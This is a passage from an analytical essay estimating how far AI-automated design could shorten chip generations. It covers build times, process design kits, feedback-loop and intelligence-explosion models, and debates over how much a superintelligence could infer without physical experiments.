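| 6 months | 33 months | 16.8 months | 7.8 months |
| 4 months | 28 months | 11.8 months | 5.8 months |
| 1 month | 20.5 months | 4.3 months | 2.8 months |

A customer who pays for priority might achieve roughly four months. One month is close to the minimum estimated earlier for a factory with no queues, plus a few days of bring-up by an AI that had prepared all its tests in advance.

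With human designers, cutting build time from six months to one makes a chip generation only 1.6 times as fast. If AI made design ten times faster, the same cut would make a generation 3.9 times as fast, so chip firms would have a much stronger reason to pay for idle machines to shorten builds. A developer with one-month builds could then fail several times and still finish before one with six-month builds. Design and 2.5 builds would take the first developer 4.3 months, while the second would need 7.8 months even if its first chip worked.

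### More chips, or more learning?

Chip firms start designing the next generation before the current one is finished. Suppose a firm has three teams that start their projects 11 months apart, and each team takes 33 months to bring a chip to market. The firm launches a chip every 11 months, but a lesson from a chip in production can shape the whole of a new design only if the team learns it before starting, and that new chip launches 33 months after the start. Overlapping the projects triples the firm's output but doesn't shorten this wait. Engineers can apply some lessons sooner by changing a half-finished design. OpenAI was close to taping out its second AI processor before the first had reached volume production, so the second design can include only lessons learned before tape-out.

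Faster design would make overlapping projects more useful. If design took 1.8 months, a firm could tape out a new version every month, each starting from the test results of a chip whose design began about eight months earlier. The firm would still have to wait those eight months to see whether an idea had worked.

An AI could also learn more from each build by testing many variants at once. One exposure can print several small test circuits side by side, so they can all share a wafer. Suppose a circuit will work at only one of 20 possible settings, and nobody can calculate which. A team that tries one setting per build, and learns each time whether it was too high or too low, may need five builds, or 30 months, to find the answer it could get in six months by putting all 20 on one wafer. Designing 20 variants, adding circuits to measure them and analysing the results takes a lot of engineering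 work, which AI would speed up. But the largest AI processors fill most of an exposure, so testing variants of a whole chip would mean paying for several sets of masks.

Variants help only with problems that someone has thought of. If all 20 versions rest on the same wrong assumption, they will all fail. This could be a serious weakness in a team of copies of one AI. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that copies of today's models have highly correlated biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. But he expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, because developers can change a neural network much more easily than a brain.

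Some tests also have to come one after another. A fault can hide other faults, as IBM found when it had to switch off a processor's data cache. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and make more. In his model, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results. He counts a good simulator among those means because it allows many tests at once. Chip designers already have unusually good simulators, so an AI could do a great deal in parallel before tape-out, but the tests that simulators can't do would still need the physical chip.

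### Would each generation improve as much?

The model gives the time between generations, but the rate of progress also depends on how much each generation improves on the last. Chips improve partly through better design and partly because factories can make smaller or more efficient transistors. New manufacturing processes have their own, slower cycle. Forethought notes that a factory can often start making a new design without delay, whereas a better lithography machine from ASML has to be built and installed first.

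Suppose a 33-month generation makes chips four times as good for the money, with one doubling from the design and one from the manufacturing process. If design generations shrink to 7.8 months and the process keeps improving at its old rate, 33 months will contain 4.2 doublings from design and one from the process. That is 5.2 doublings instead of two, so chips improve 2.6 times as fast, even though generations arrive 4.2 times as fast. If each short generation gains only half as much from design, the total is 3.1 doublings and chips improve only 1.6 times as fast.

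Each chip generation could well bring a smaller gain if generations were shorter. AI software would have changed less since the last chip, so designers would have fewer new needs to meet, and most generations would have no new manufacturing process to exploit. On the other hand, an AI could put far more thought into each design than people do now, and there may be a lot of room to improve on human designs. Forethought's interviewees guessed that a "perfect" design for a GPU, the kind of processor Nvidia makes, might deliver 10 to 100 times as much computing per dollar, or more.

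The room for improvement would eventually run out. Forethought roughly estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, which would take about nine years at two doublings every 33 months, or three and a half years at 5.2 doublings every 33 months. After that, designers would need a different kind of hardware. Factories would have measured it less thoroughly, so the first designs might need more builds.

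### From a better chip to more computing power

A working sample doesn't help AI much until a factory makes the chip in quantity. AMD's Venice processor was due to launch at least eight months after AMD had a working sample. If every generation needs eight months for this step, the present total rises from 33 to 41 months. The total would be 15.8 months with tenfold faster design and one build, and 14 months with instant design. The maximum speed-up therefore falls from 5.5 times to 2.9 times. A developer could shorten this step by starting volume production before testing was complete.

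Enough of the new chips then have to be made to noticeably raise the world's total computing power. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If all factories switched at once to a chip twice as fast, and made as many as they would have made of the old one, after seven months the stock would be three times its starting size instead of twice, a gain of 50%. After 14 months it would be seven times its starting size instead of four, a gain of 75%. If the stock grew more slowly, the new chip would take longer to make a difference. But a single AI company that bought most of the early supply could benefit much sooner than the world as a whole.

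The same estimate shows how much computing power can grow even if design gets no faster. A stock that doubles every seven months grows 26-fold in 33 months. Much of that growth comes from AI companies buying more chips, which they can keep doing while engineers work on the next design.

### The three feedback loops

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and researchers disagree about how long it would last. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

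| Loop | Main delay | Rough chance that the loop would accelerate by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less for smaller improvements | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% |

The probabilities assume that AI has taken over all the work in a loop, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Both the probabilities and the delays increase down the table, so a loop that takes longer to start can still be more likely to speed up.

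Whether a loop accelerates depends on what Davidson and colleagues call r, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. This r is unrelated to the r in the earlier model of chip errors. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last. If r is above 1, the technology more than doubles in the meantime and supplies more than twice as much AI labour, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

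For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start with a historical estimate of r of about 5, based on all spending on hardware research. They assume that human thought makes up 60% of the inputs, which gives 3, and then double this to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable AI. They lower this to 4 because researchers have already found the easiest ideas, and lower it further because some experts think the current kind of chip is near its limits. They still expect r to be comfortably above 1, but put the chance of acceleration at only about 65%.

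The 65% is very rough, as its authors say, and the long wait for each build makes it more doubtful. In the past, research effort grew slowly enough for factories to keep up with the tests that engineers wanted. If AI multiplied research effort by a hundred in one year, engineers could still fit only two successive six-month builds into that year. Trammell makes the same objection to using historical growth rates this way. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so the historical record is weak evidence of what happens when researchers are suddenly abundant. Taking 60% of the historical figure also assumes that extra thought can keep replacing wafers and equipment at a steady rate, which seems doubtful for facts that engineers can learn only from a physical chip.

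### Can a slow loop still explode?

A delay limits how often a loop can turn, but it doesn't decide whether the loop grows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separates the two. He calls the time for one turn of a loop its generation time, and illustrates it with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers run on computers whose speed has just doubled after two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is

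2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In the model, speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doesn't know of anyone in the field who expects this mathematical singularity to happen literally.

Now suppose that each doubling takes at least six months because it needs a new build. Computers are then 16 times as fast after four years and 256 times as fast after six. There is no singularity, but speed still quadruples every year, whereas the model's first doubling took two years.

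Growth can keep accelerating even with a fixed delay, if each turn brings a larger gain than the last. Ord considers a case in which each turn adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four turns, which would take two years at six months each. Real chips couldn't sustain gains like the 43-fold jump in the last turn, but the example shows that a long build time can't by itself rule out very rapid progress. Ord also shows that growth stays finite, however much each turn adds, unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, so any fixed minimum rules out a singularity.

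Forethought sees no obvious reason why chip technology couldn't double every few days if factories could make chips in a day. It notes that fruit fly populations, brains included, can double in days, though it acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run many kinds of software as a chip can. With today's methods, a single wafer moving through an empty factory would still need about two weeks. A factory that makes chips in a day would have to work very differently, and developing one would itself take physical trials.

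### Would software have to wait for better chips?

Software improvements need no masks or wafers, so developers can use a better AI to work on the next improvement almost at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, contrast this with hardware, which typically depends on years-long cycles of manufacturing and construction. They consider a case where AI does all AI research and no other limit applies. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. By then, a project in the chip model that began on the same day, with tenfold faster design and 2.5 builds, would only just be going into production. The software acceleration could therefore be well under way before the first chip designed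 during it went on sale.

The case rests on estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimates are uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval extends below 1. Chan and colleagues also warn that computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to software may have come from using more chips. In that case, r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

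Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the same question with a fixed number of chips and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. In his model, AI has to learn more kinds of research task and do more work per unit of computing power. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips are spread across more tasks and each gets less computing power. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. More chips would help in those cases, because they add AI researchers just as greater efficiency does.

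Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. They also need chips for their experiments, and most of the dispute is about whether those would run short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the economists' version of the argument. Let L be research labour and C the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally, a standard formula for the pace of progress is

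pace = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. With ρ = −0.2 and unlimited labour, the labour term vanishes and the pace is (½)^(−5) = 32 times today's, close to Forethought's figure of about 30. Progress could not go faster than that without more computing, but at 30 times today's pace, what now takes a year would take about 12 days.

Nobody knows the right value of ρ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used records from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far labour can replace computing. Their basic model suggests that labour can replace computing easily. A second model, which allows for the fact that useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the biggest current models, suggests the opposite.

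The main question is whether researchers can learn what works at full scale from small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to doubt this, since much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help mainly in very large training runs. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve the extrapolation.

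Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that more efficient software might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. That works if the experiments stay the same size. But if a company uses every gain in efficiency to train a more powerful model, and a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of that model's size, the same chips will run no more experiments than before. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, had studied the economics of AI improving itself. In a note published by METR (2026), they list shortages of data, experiments and computing power among the things that could end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Given how widely the estimates differ, an acceleration through software alone seems about as likely as not.

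The chip loop could matter a great deal even if software accelerates first. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors. Because advances in one sector help the others, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. If Ord is right, delays in the real loops would prevent the singularity, but growth could still be very fast.

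Forethought describes a "bumpy" takeoff in which software improves about a thousandfold, then slows down until better chips arrive. The length of that slowdown would depend largely on how long the chips took to build and produce. With instant design, six-month builds and eight months to reach volume production, the first chips designed by the new AI would arrive in quantity after 14 months if they worked first time, or 23 months if they needed 2.5 builds. Meanwhile, AI companies would still receive chips of older designs. If the stock of computing power kept doubling every seven months, it would grow fourfold in 14 months and almost tenfold in 23, though it might not keep up that pace without better designs.

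## Does the chip record say anything about other hardware?

The chip record is good evidence about new designs that use parts someone has already measured. It is weak evidence about new manufacturing processes, and weaker still about devices that depend on poorly understood physics. Chip designers can manage with two or three builds because a factory has already run many physical tests for them. Most other engineers lack such measurements and would probably need more builds, but many can make and test a prototype in days.

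### Why can engineers simulate a chip so well?

Digital logic removes small electrical errors at each gate. Suppose a chip represents 0 by 0 volts and 1 by 0.7 volts, and each gate treats anything below 0.25 volts as a 0. If noise lifts a 0 to 0.1 volts, the next gate still treats it as a 0 and outputs a clean 0 or 0.7 volts. In an analog circuit, the errors can build up. If a signal passes through 100 amplifiers in a row that should leave its size unchanged, but each makes it 1% larger, it ends up 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7 times its proper size.

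A simulator of digital logic can therefore track ones and zeros and ignore the exact voltages. Separate software checks the timing, and it doesn't need much physics either. A gate's input draws almost no steady current, so connecting it to a second gate slows the second gate by a predictable amount but doesn't change that gate's output. Engineers work out the delay of each standard cell once, for a range of conditions, and store the results in a table. The timing software then adds up the delays along each path. One commenter on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* points out that transistor designers have to simulate how charge flows through a particular shape, but that a circuit simulator leaves this out.

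Random errors in gate delays partly cancel along a signal's path. Suppose a signal passes through 20 gates that take 10 picoseconds each, with independent random errors of about 1 picosecond. The whole path takes 200 picoseconds, with a typical error of √20 ≈ 4.5 picoseconds, or about 2%. But if every gate is 10% slower than the factory's models predict, the errors add up and the signal arrives 20 picoseconds late. Designers leave a margin for such errors, and a firm can often get a slow chip to work by lowering its clock speed. A slower clock doesn't help when a signal arrives too early and overwrites data that a circuit still needs.

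The factory also restricts what designers may draw. Its design rules set a minimum wire width, a minimum gap between wires and many other limits. Nearly every shape in a layout therefore resembles one the factory has already made, which makes the parts predictable.

### How a factory makes a process design kit

The process design kit (PDK), which contains these rules and models, starts with test wafers. Engineers print transistors of many sizes, long zigzag wires that reveal breaks, and loops of gates that switch continuously at a rate that shows how fast the gates are. They measure all of these at different voltages and temperatures, then fit equations to the results.

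Physics supplies the form of the equations and the wafers supply the numbers. For older, larger transistors, a textbook formula gives the current through a transistor that is fully on:

I = K(V − V_t)²

Here V is the voltage on the transistor's control terminal, V_t is the threshold at which it starts to conduct, and K depends on its size and materials. Suppose a test transistor carries 16 microamps at 0.7 volts and 36 microamps at 0.9 volts. Those two measurements give a V_t of 0.3 volts and a K of 100 microamps per volt squared. The formula then predicts 25 microamps at 0.8 volts without another measurement. Modern transistors are too small for this formula, and their models can have hundreds of parameters, but engineers still fit them to measurements in the same way. They also measure how much supposedly identical transistors differ, and the kit includes slow and fast versions of each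 model so that designers can check both extremes.

Early versions of a kit are based partly on simulations and targets, because the process is still changing. As the factory runs more wafers, it corrects the models and rules, and design teams have to recheck their layouts against each new version. Versions numbered below 1.0 are usually preliminary. Intel released version 1.0 of the kit for its 18A process in July 2024, about a year and a half before laptops with the first 18A processors went on general sale. Factories keep measuring after production starts, using small test circuits in the gaps between the chips on each wafer.

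Every later design on the process benefits from this work. If developing a process takes N rounds of test wafers, M designs then use it, and each design needs n builds, then

physical trials per design = n + N/M

Suppose, with invented values, that a process takes 40 rounds of test wafers, 100 designs use it, and each design takes 2.5 builds. Each design then accounts for 2.9 trials, which is its 2.5 builds plus 0.4 of a round. If only one design used the process, it would account for 42.5. The usual count of two or three builds leaves out the rounds. Sharing the test wafers among more designs lowers the number of trials per design, but the factory still has to run all 40 rounds before designers can rely on the results, although it can overlap many of them.

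An AI that invented a new kind of transistor would have to repeat most of those tests, because measurements of silicon transistors give only limited help with, say, carbon nanotube transistors. Even a partly new process can cause trouble, as Nvidia seems to have found with Blackwell's packaging.

An AI also needs access to the measurements. Factories generally give their kits only to customers who agree to keep them secret. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the limits of AI progress, notes that firms hold much valuable knowledge as trade secrets, so developers may be unable to train AI on it. This secrecy would hardly hinder an AI working for one of TSMC's customers, but it would considerably hinder one trying to design a chip process from public information.

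### Are chips the easiest case?

Mechanical engineers have long argued that their work cannot copy chip design. In *Background*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Whitney (2006) says that several physical phenomena operate at once in every design, and that models and simulations cannot cover everything important. Engineers therefore have to design and test the parts separately, then test them together. He warns that a "digital" approach, in which designers plug standard modules together, will not work and may not even lead to a good design.

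An electric motor has to deliver power, and doing so produces heat, wear and vibration. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% for each degree Celsius, so if the windings warm from 20°C to 120°C, the same current produces roughly 40% more heat. The heat also makes the metal expand, which changes the gaps between moving parts and may increase vibration. Designers can keep such side effects small in a logic gate because it only has to pass on information, which takes very little power.

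Chips are losing some of this advantage. Jalapeño's 128-chip systems draw about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, as much as a small electric heater. That much heat can bend a chip's package, as reportedly happened with Blackwell, so package designers face the kind of problem Whitney describes.

Chips are harder to get right than most hardware in other respects. For a device with 10 billion parts to have a 99% chance of containing no faulty part, each part must have less than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being faulty. With 1,000 parts, one in 100,000 is good enough. This exaggerates the difference, because chipmakers include spare memory cells and can switch off a faulty processor core. Designers also copy circuits many times, so they don't make 10 billion separate decisions. Still, a technician can file down a badly fitting bracket or tighten a loose belt, but nobody can repair chip wiring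 by hand in any quantity.

The largest difference between chips and other hardware may be the time a trial takes. Chips need unusually few builds, but each one takes unusually long. In the earlier model, 2.5 builds at six months each take 15 months. A team developing a small robot might need 30 prototypes, but if it can make and test one every two days, all 30 take two months. The pessimist may be right that most hardware needs more physical trials than a chip does, but that doesn't necessarily make progress slower.

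In a comment at Understanding AI, one writer argues that a million AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but someone would still have to build and test it, and AI has limited room to speed up those steps. First-pass success in chips gives little reason to expect rockets to need less testing, because a rocket engine combines heat, vibration and chemistry in ways that no standard design kit describes.

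### How much could a superintelligence infer without tests?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has argued for years that the human need for experiments is a poor guide to what a much better mind would need. In his story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of information a second, adding up to just over four million bits in about a month and a half. Many people in this world are as brilliant as Einstein, and over several decades and a few more such messages they work out much of the physics of the universe that sent them. Later they read a handful of the senders' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the senders had.

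Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though he doesn't say it would be confident of the theory. In *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, the AI safety organisation where he works, he adds that the upper bounds on learning from evidence seem very high. Each bit can at most halve the probability of the remaining hypotheses. At that rate, 20 bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

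However, the photograph has to contain the relevant information. Yudkowsky himself writes in the story that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The blogger titotal disputed the falling-apple claim in a reply, and a rough calculation supports the objection. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes the predictions for a slow fall by roughly one part in a billion, while a webcam image is only about a thousand pixels high. A good enough mathematician might think of both theories, but the frames couldn't show which was right.

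Theory has sometimes gone well ahead of experiment. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got to space. His equation relates a rocket's gain in speed to its exhaust speed u and to its mass before and after burning its fuel:

gain in speed = u × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Reaching orbit takes a gain in speed of roughly 9.4 kilometres a second. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must start with 8.5 times its final mass. With a gunpowder-like fuel at 1 kilometre a second, it must start with about 12,000 times its final mass. The rocket equation shows which approach could work, but not how to build a pump or a combustion chamber that survives the flight. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it chose successful predictions,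 and that a list of the failures might look much worse.

#### The cost of calculating from physics

For most hardware, an AI could look up the basic laws, but it would still need to calculate what they imply, which can take an enormous amount of computation. An exact quantum calculation has to account for every possible arrangement of the electrons. On a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, so 28 electrons have 1,000^28 = 10^84 possible arrangements, too many for any computer to store a number for each.

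Physicists use approximations instead, for example to predict the band gap, the energy an electron in a material needs before it can help carry a current. Transistors depend on this property. A common, fast approximation often gives less than half the true value. A much better one was still off by 7% to 11% for a few simple materials, including diamond, in a 2006 comparison. Its computing time also grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons instead of the third. If the fast method takes a minute for 100 electrons and the better one takes 100 minutes, then for 1,000 electrons the fast method takes 17 hours and the better one nearly two years.

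Small errors can have large effects. In pure silicon at room temperature, a 10% error in the band gap changes the predicted number of freely moving electrons about ninefold. Chip designers avoid this problem because others have measured silicon's band gap very precisely. If nobody has made a material yet, its designer has to rely on a calculated band gap.

Better algorithms may help. Another commenter on the nanobot essay notes that approximate methods already give fairly accurate results for many molecules, that AI has begun to improve these methods, and that a superintelligence might quickly make improvements that would otherwise take years. Even if an exact calculation is impossible, an approximate one that takes less computation may be good enough. But there may not be such an approximation for every property an engineer might need.

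Even perfect calculation leaves out facts about particular objects. A piece of silicon's behaviour depends on its impurities, temperature and crystal flaws. An AI can't work out how much one furnace in a new factory drifts during the day unless it has observed something related to the drift. In the simple error model at the start, these facts belong to k, the part that reasoning cannot remove.

#### Feedback from use

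Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, emphasise what people learn from using a product. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, summarises their view that developers have to wait for data from real failures, and that people may be unwilling to use a system until it fails less often. Narayanan's slides, *AI Normal Technology*, cite self-driving cars, which took decades.

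Second Thoughts gives the small example of Waymo self-driving cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. Each car may have followed its rules correctly, and the problem appeared only when a group of them gathered in one place. But it involved no unknown physics, and someone who thought to simulate a full parking lot could have found it, so a more capable designer might have needed less feedback than Waymo did. The argument that designers need feedback is stronger when they don't know how people will behave, and it matters less to an AI company that builds chips for its own data centres and can choose how much risk to take.

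### Can a designer avoid what it can't predict?

Yudkowsky often answers critics by citing protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and sceptics once told him that predicting this shape might be too hard even for a superintelligence. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that was far from superintelligent, later learned to predict many shapes accurately.

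AlphaFold is good evidence that people can be wrong when they confidently call a calculation impossible. But it provides little evidence that an AI could do without experiments, because its developers trained it on well over 100,000 protein shapes that scientists had measured over some five decades. AlphaFold relied on that database roughly as a chip designer relies on a PDK. Similar opportunities may therefore exist in fields with plenty of published measurements, but probably not in fields with few.

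The better reply is that a designer can choose what to build. Predicting how a given protein folds is hard, but someone designing a new one needs only a single chain whose folding is easy to predict. A comment under *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* makes this point, and chip factories already apply the same idea with design rules that forbid unfamiliar shapes. A cautious AI could likewise use well-understood materials, leave wide margins and accept lower performance.

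Caution works only if the designer can tell which predictions to trust. Suppose 1% of a million candidate designs would work, and the AI judges each candidate correctly 99% of the time. It approves 9,900 designs that work and 9,900 that don't, so a design picked at random from the approved ones has an even chance of failing. To cut that chance to 1%, the AI would have to approve only about one in 10,000 of the bad designs, instead of one in 100. Testing several approved designs at once is much easier and can take the place of that improvement. If the AI builds five of them side by side, at least one will work 97% of the time, provided their failures are independent and don't come from a shared mistake.

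The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists other ways to manage with fewer or faster tests. The AI could find that old data already contain the answer, look for a quicker test of equal quality, or test many things at once and untangle the results afterwards. Human engineers already do some of this untangling. Suppose a team wants to know how seven furnace settings, each either high or low, affect a film's thickness. If the team changes one setting at a time and does every run four times to average out the noise, it needs 32 runs, including the four with nothing changed. If it changes several settings in each run, in a suitable pattern, it can estimate all seven effects just as precisely from eight runs. This shortcut assumes that the effects add up. If two settings interact, the team may mistake the interaction for the effect of a third setting, and someone has to notice this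 and do more runs. An AI should be good at planning such experiments, but they reduce only the number of runs, not the time each one takes.

The website also suggests building a device that works whichever way the facts turn out. Its example is the first GPS satellites, which it says carried one clock program with Einstein's corrections and one without. A designer can't include a separate version for every possibility, because ten unknown quantities with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations. But if each unknown has its own adjustment, the device needs only ten, and an engineer can set them after it is finished. Someone still has to make the measurements, but they might take minutes, while another build of a chip would take months. This is probably the most useful of the suggestions for hardware that is slow to build.

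It is uncertain how many tests would remain. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the book's website, predicts that physical testing would be only a small hindrance to a superintelligence. It cites living cells as proof that tiny machines can copy themselves, and notes that algae can double in less than a day. Cells do prove this, but evolution needed an enormous number of trials to produce them. Their speed is more relevant, because if an AI could test designs in living cells and get results within days, it could tolerate many failures, and the claim that it needs no tests would matter much less.

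*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* adds that people have had some success in fields where failure is deadly and trial and error is by definition impossible. This is a fair objection to the view that practice is the only way to learn, but engineers in such fields, like the builders of space probes, still test the parts first and rely on evidence from earlier machines.

### Which hardware resembles a chip?

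The table sorts hardware by how much people have already measured and how long a trial takes. The times are rough guesses, except for chips.

| Hardware | Already measured | Time for one trial | What the chip record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip on an established process | Transistors, wires and gates | Months | Few builds, and fewer with better designers |
| Circuit board made from standard chips | Finished chips and other components | Days to weeks | A similar number of builds or fewer |
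| Small machine made from standard motors and gears | Parts, but few of their interactions | Days to weeks | A minimum for the number of builds, and nothing about their length |
| New chip process or packaging method | Some materials and machines | Weeks to months | Very little, since a PDK comes only afterwards |
| New kind of molecular machine | Very little | Unknown | Almost nothing |

The estimate for the small machine depends most on judgement. An AI could learn from earlier machines how the parts interact, much as a new chip team can learn from old bug reports. It could also choose an oversized motor or a heavier frame to avoid effects that it can't calculate. Both would reduce the number of prototypes, perhaps to fewer than a typical chip needs, so the minimum in the table applies only to designs that push performance as hard as chip designs do.

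Forethought's chip technology loop needs progress in both design and manufacturing, but the survey record covers only design. A record for new processes would have to count the rounds of test wafers from the first experiment to a finished PDK, and factories don't publish that number. An AI developer in a hurry would have good reason to keep using processes that have already been measured while they still leave room for better designs. It could start the slow tests of new processes at the same time, so that the measurements are ready when the old ones no longer leave that room.
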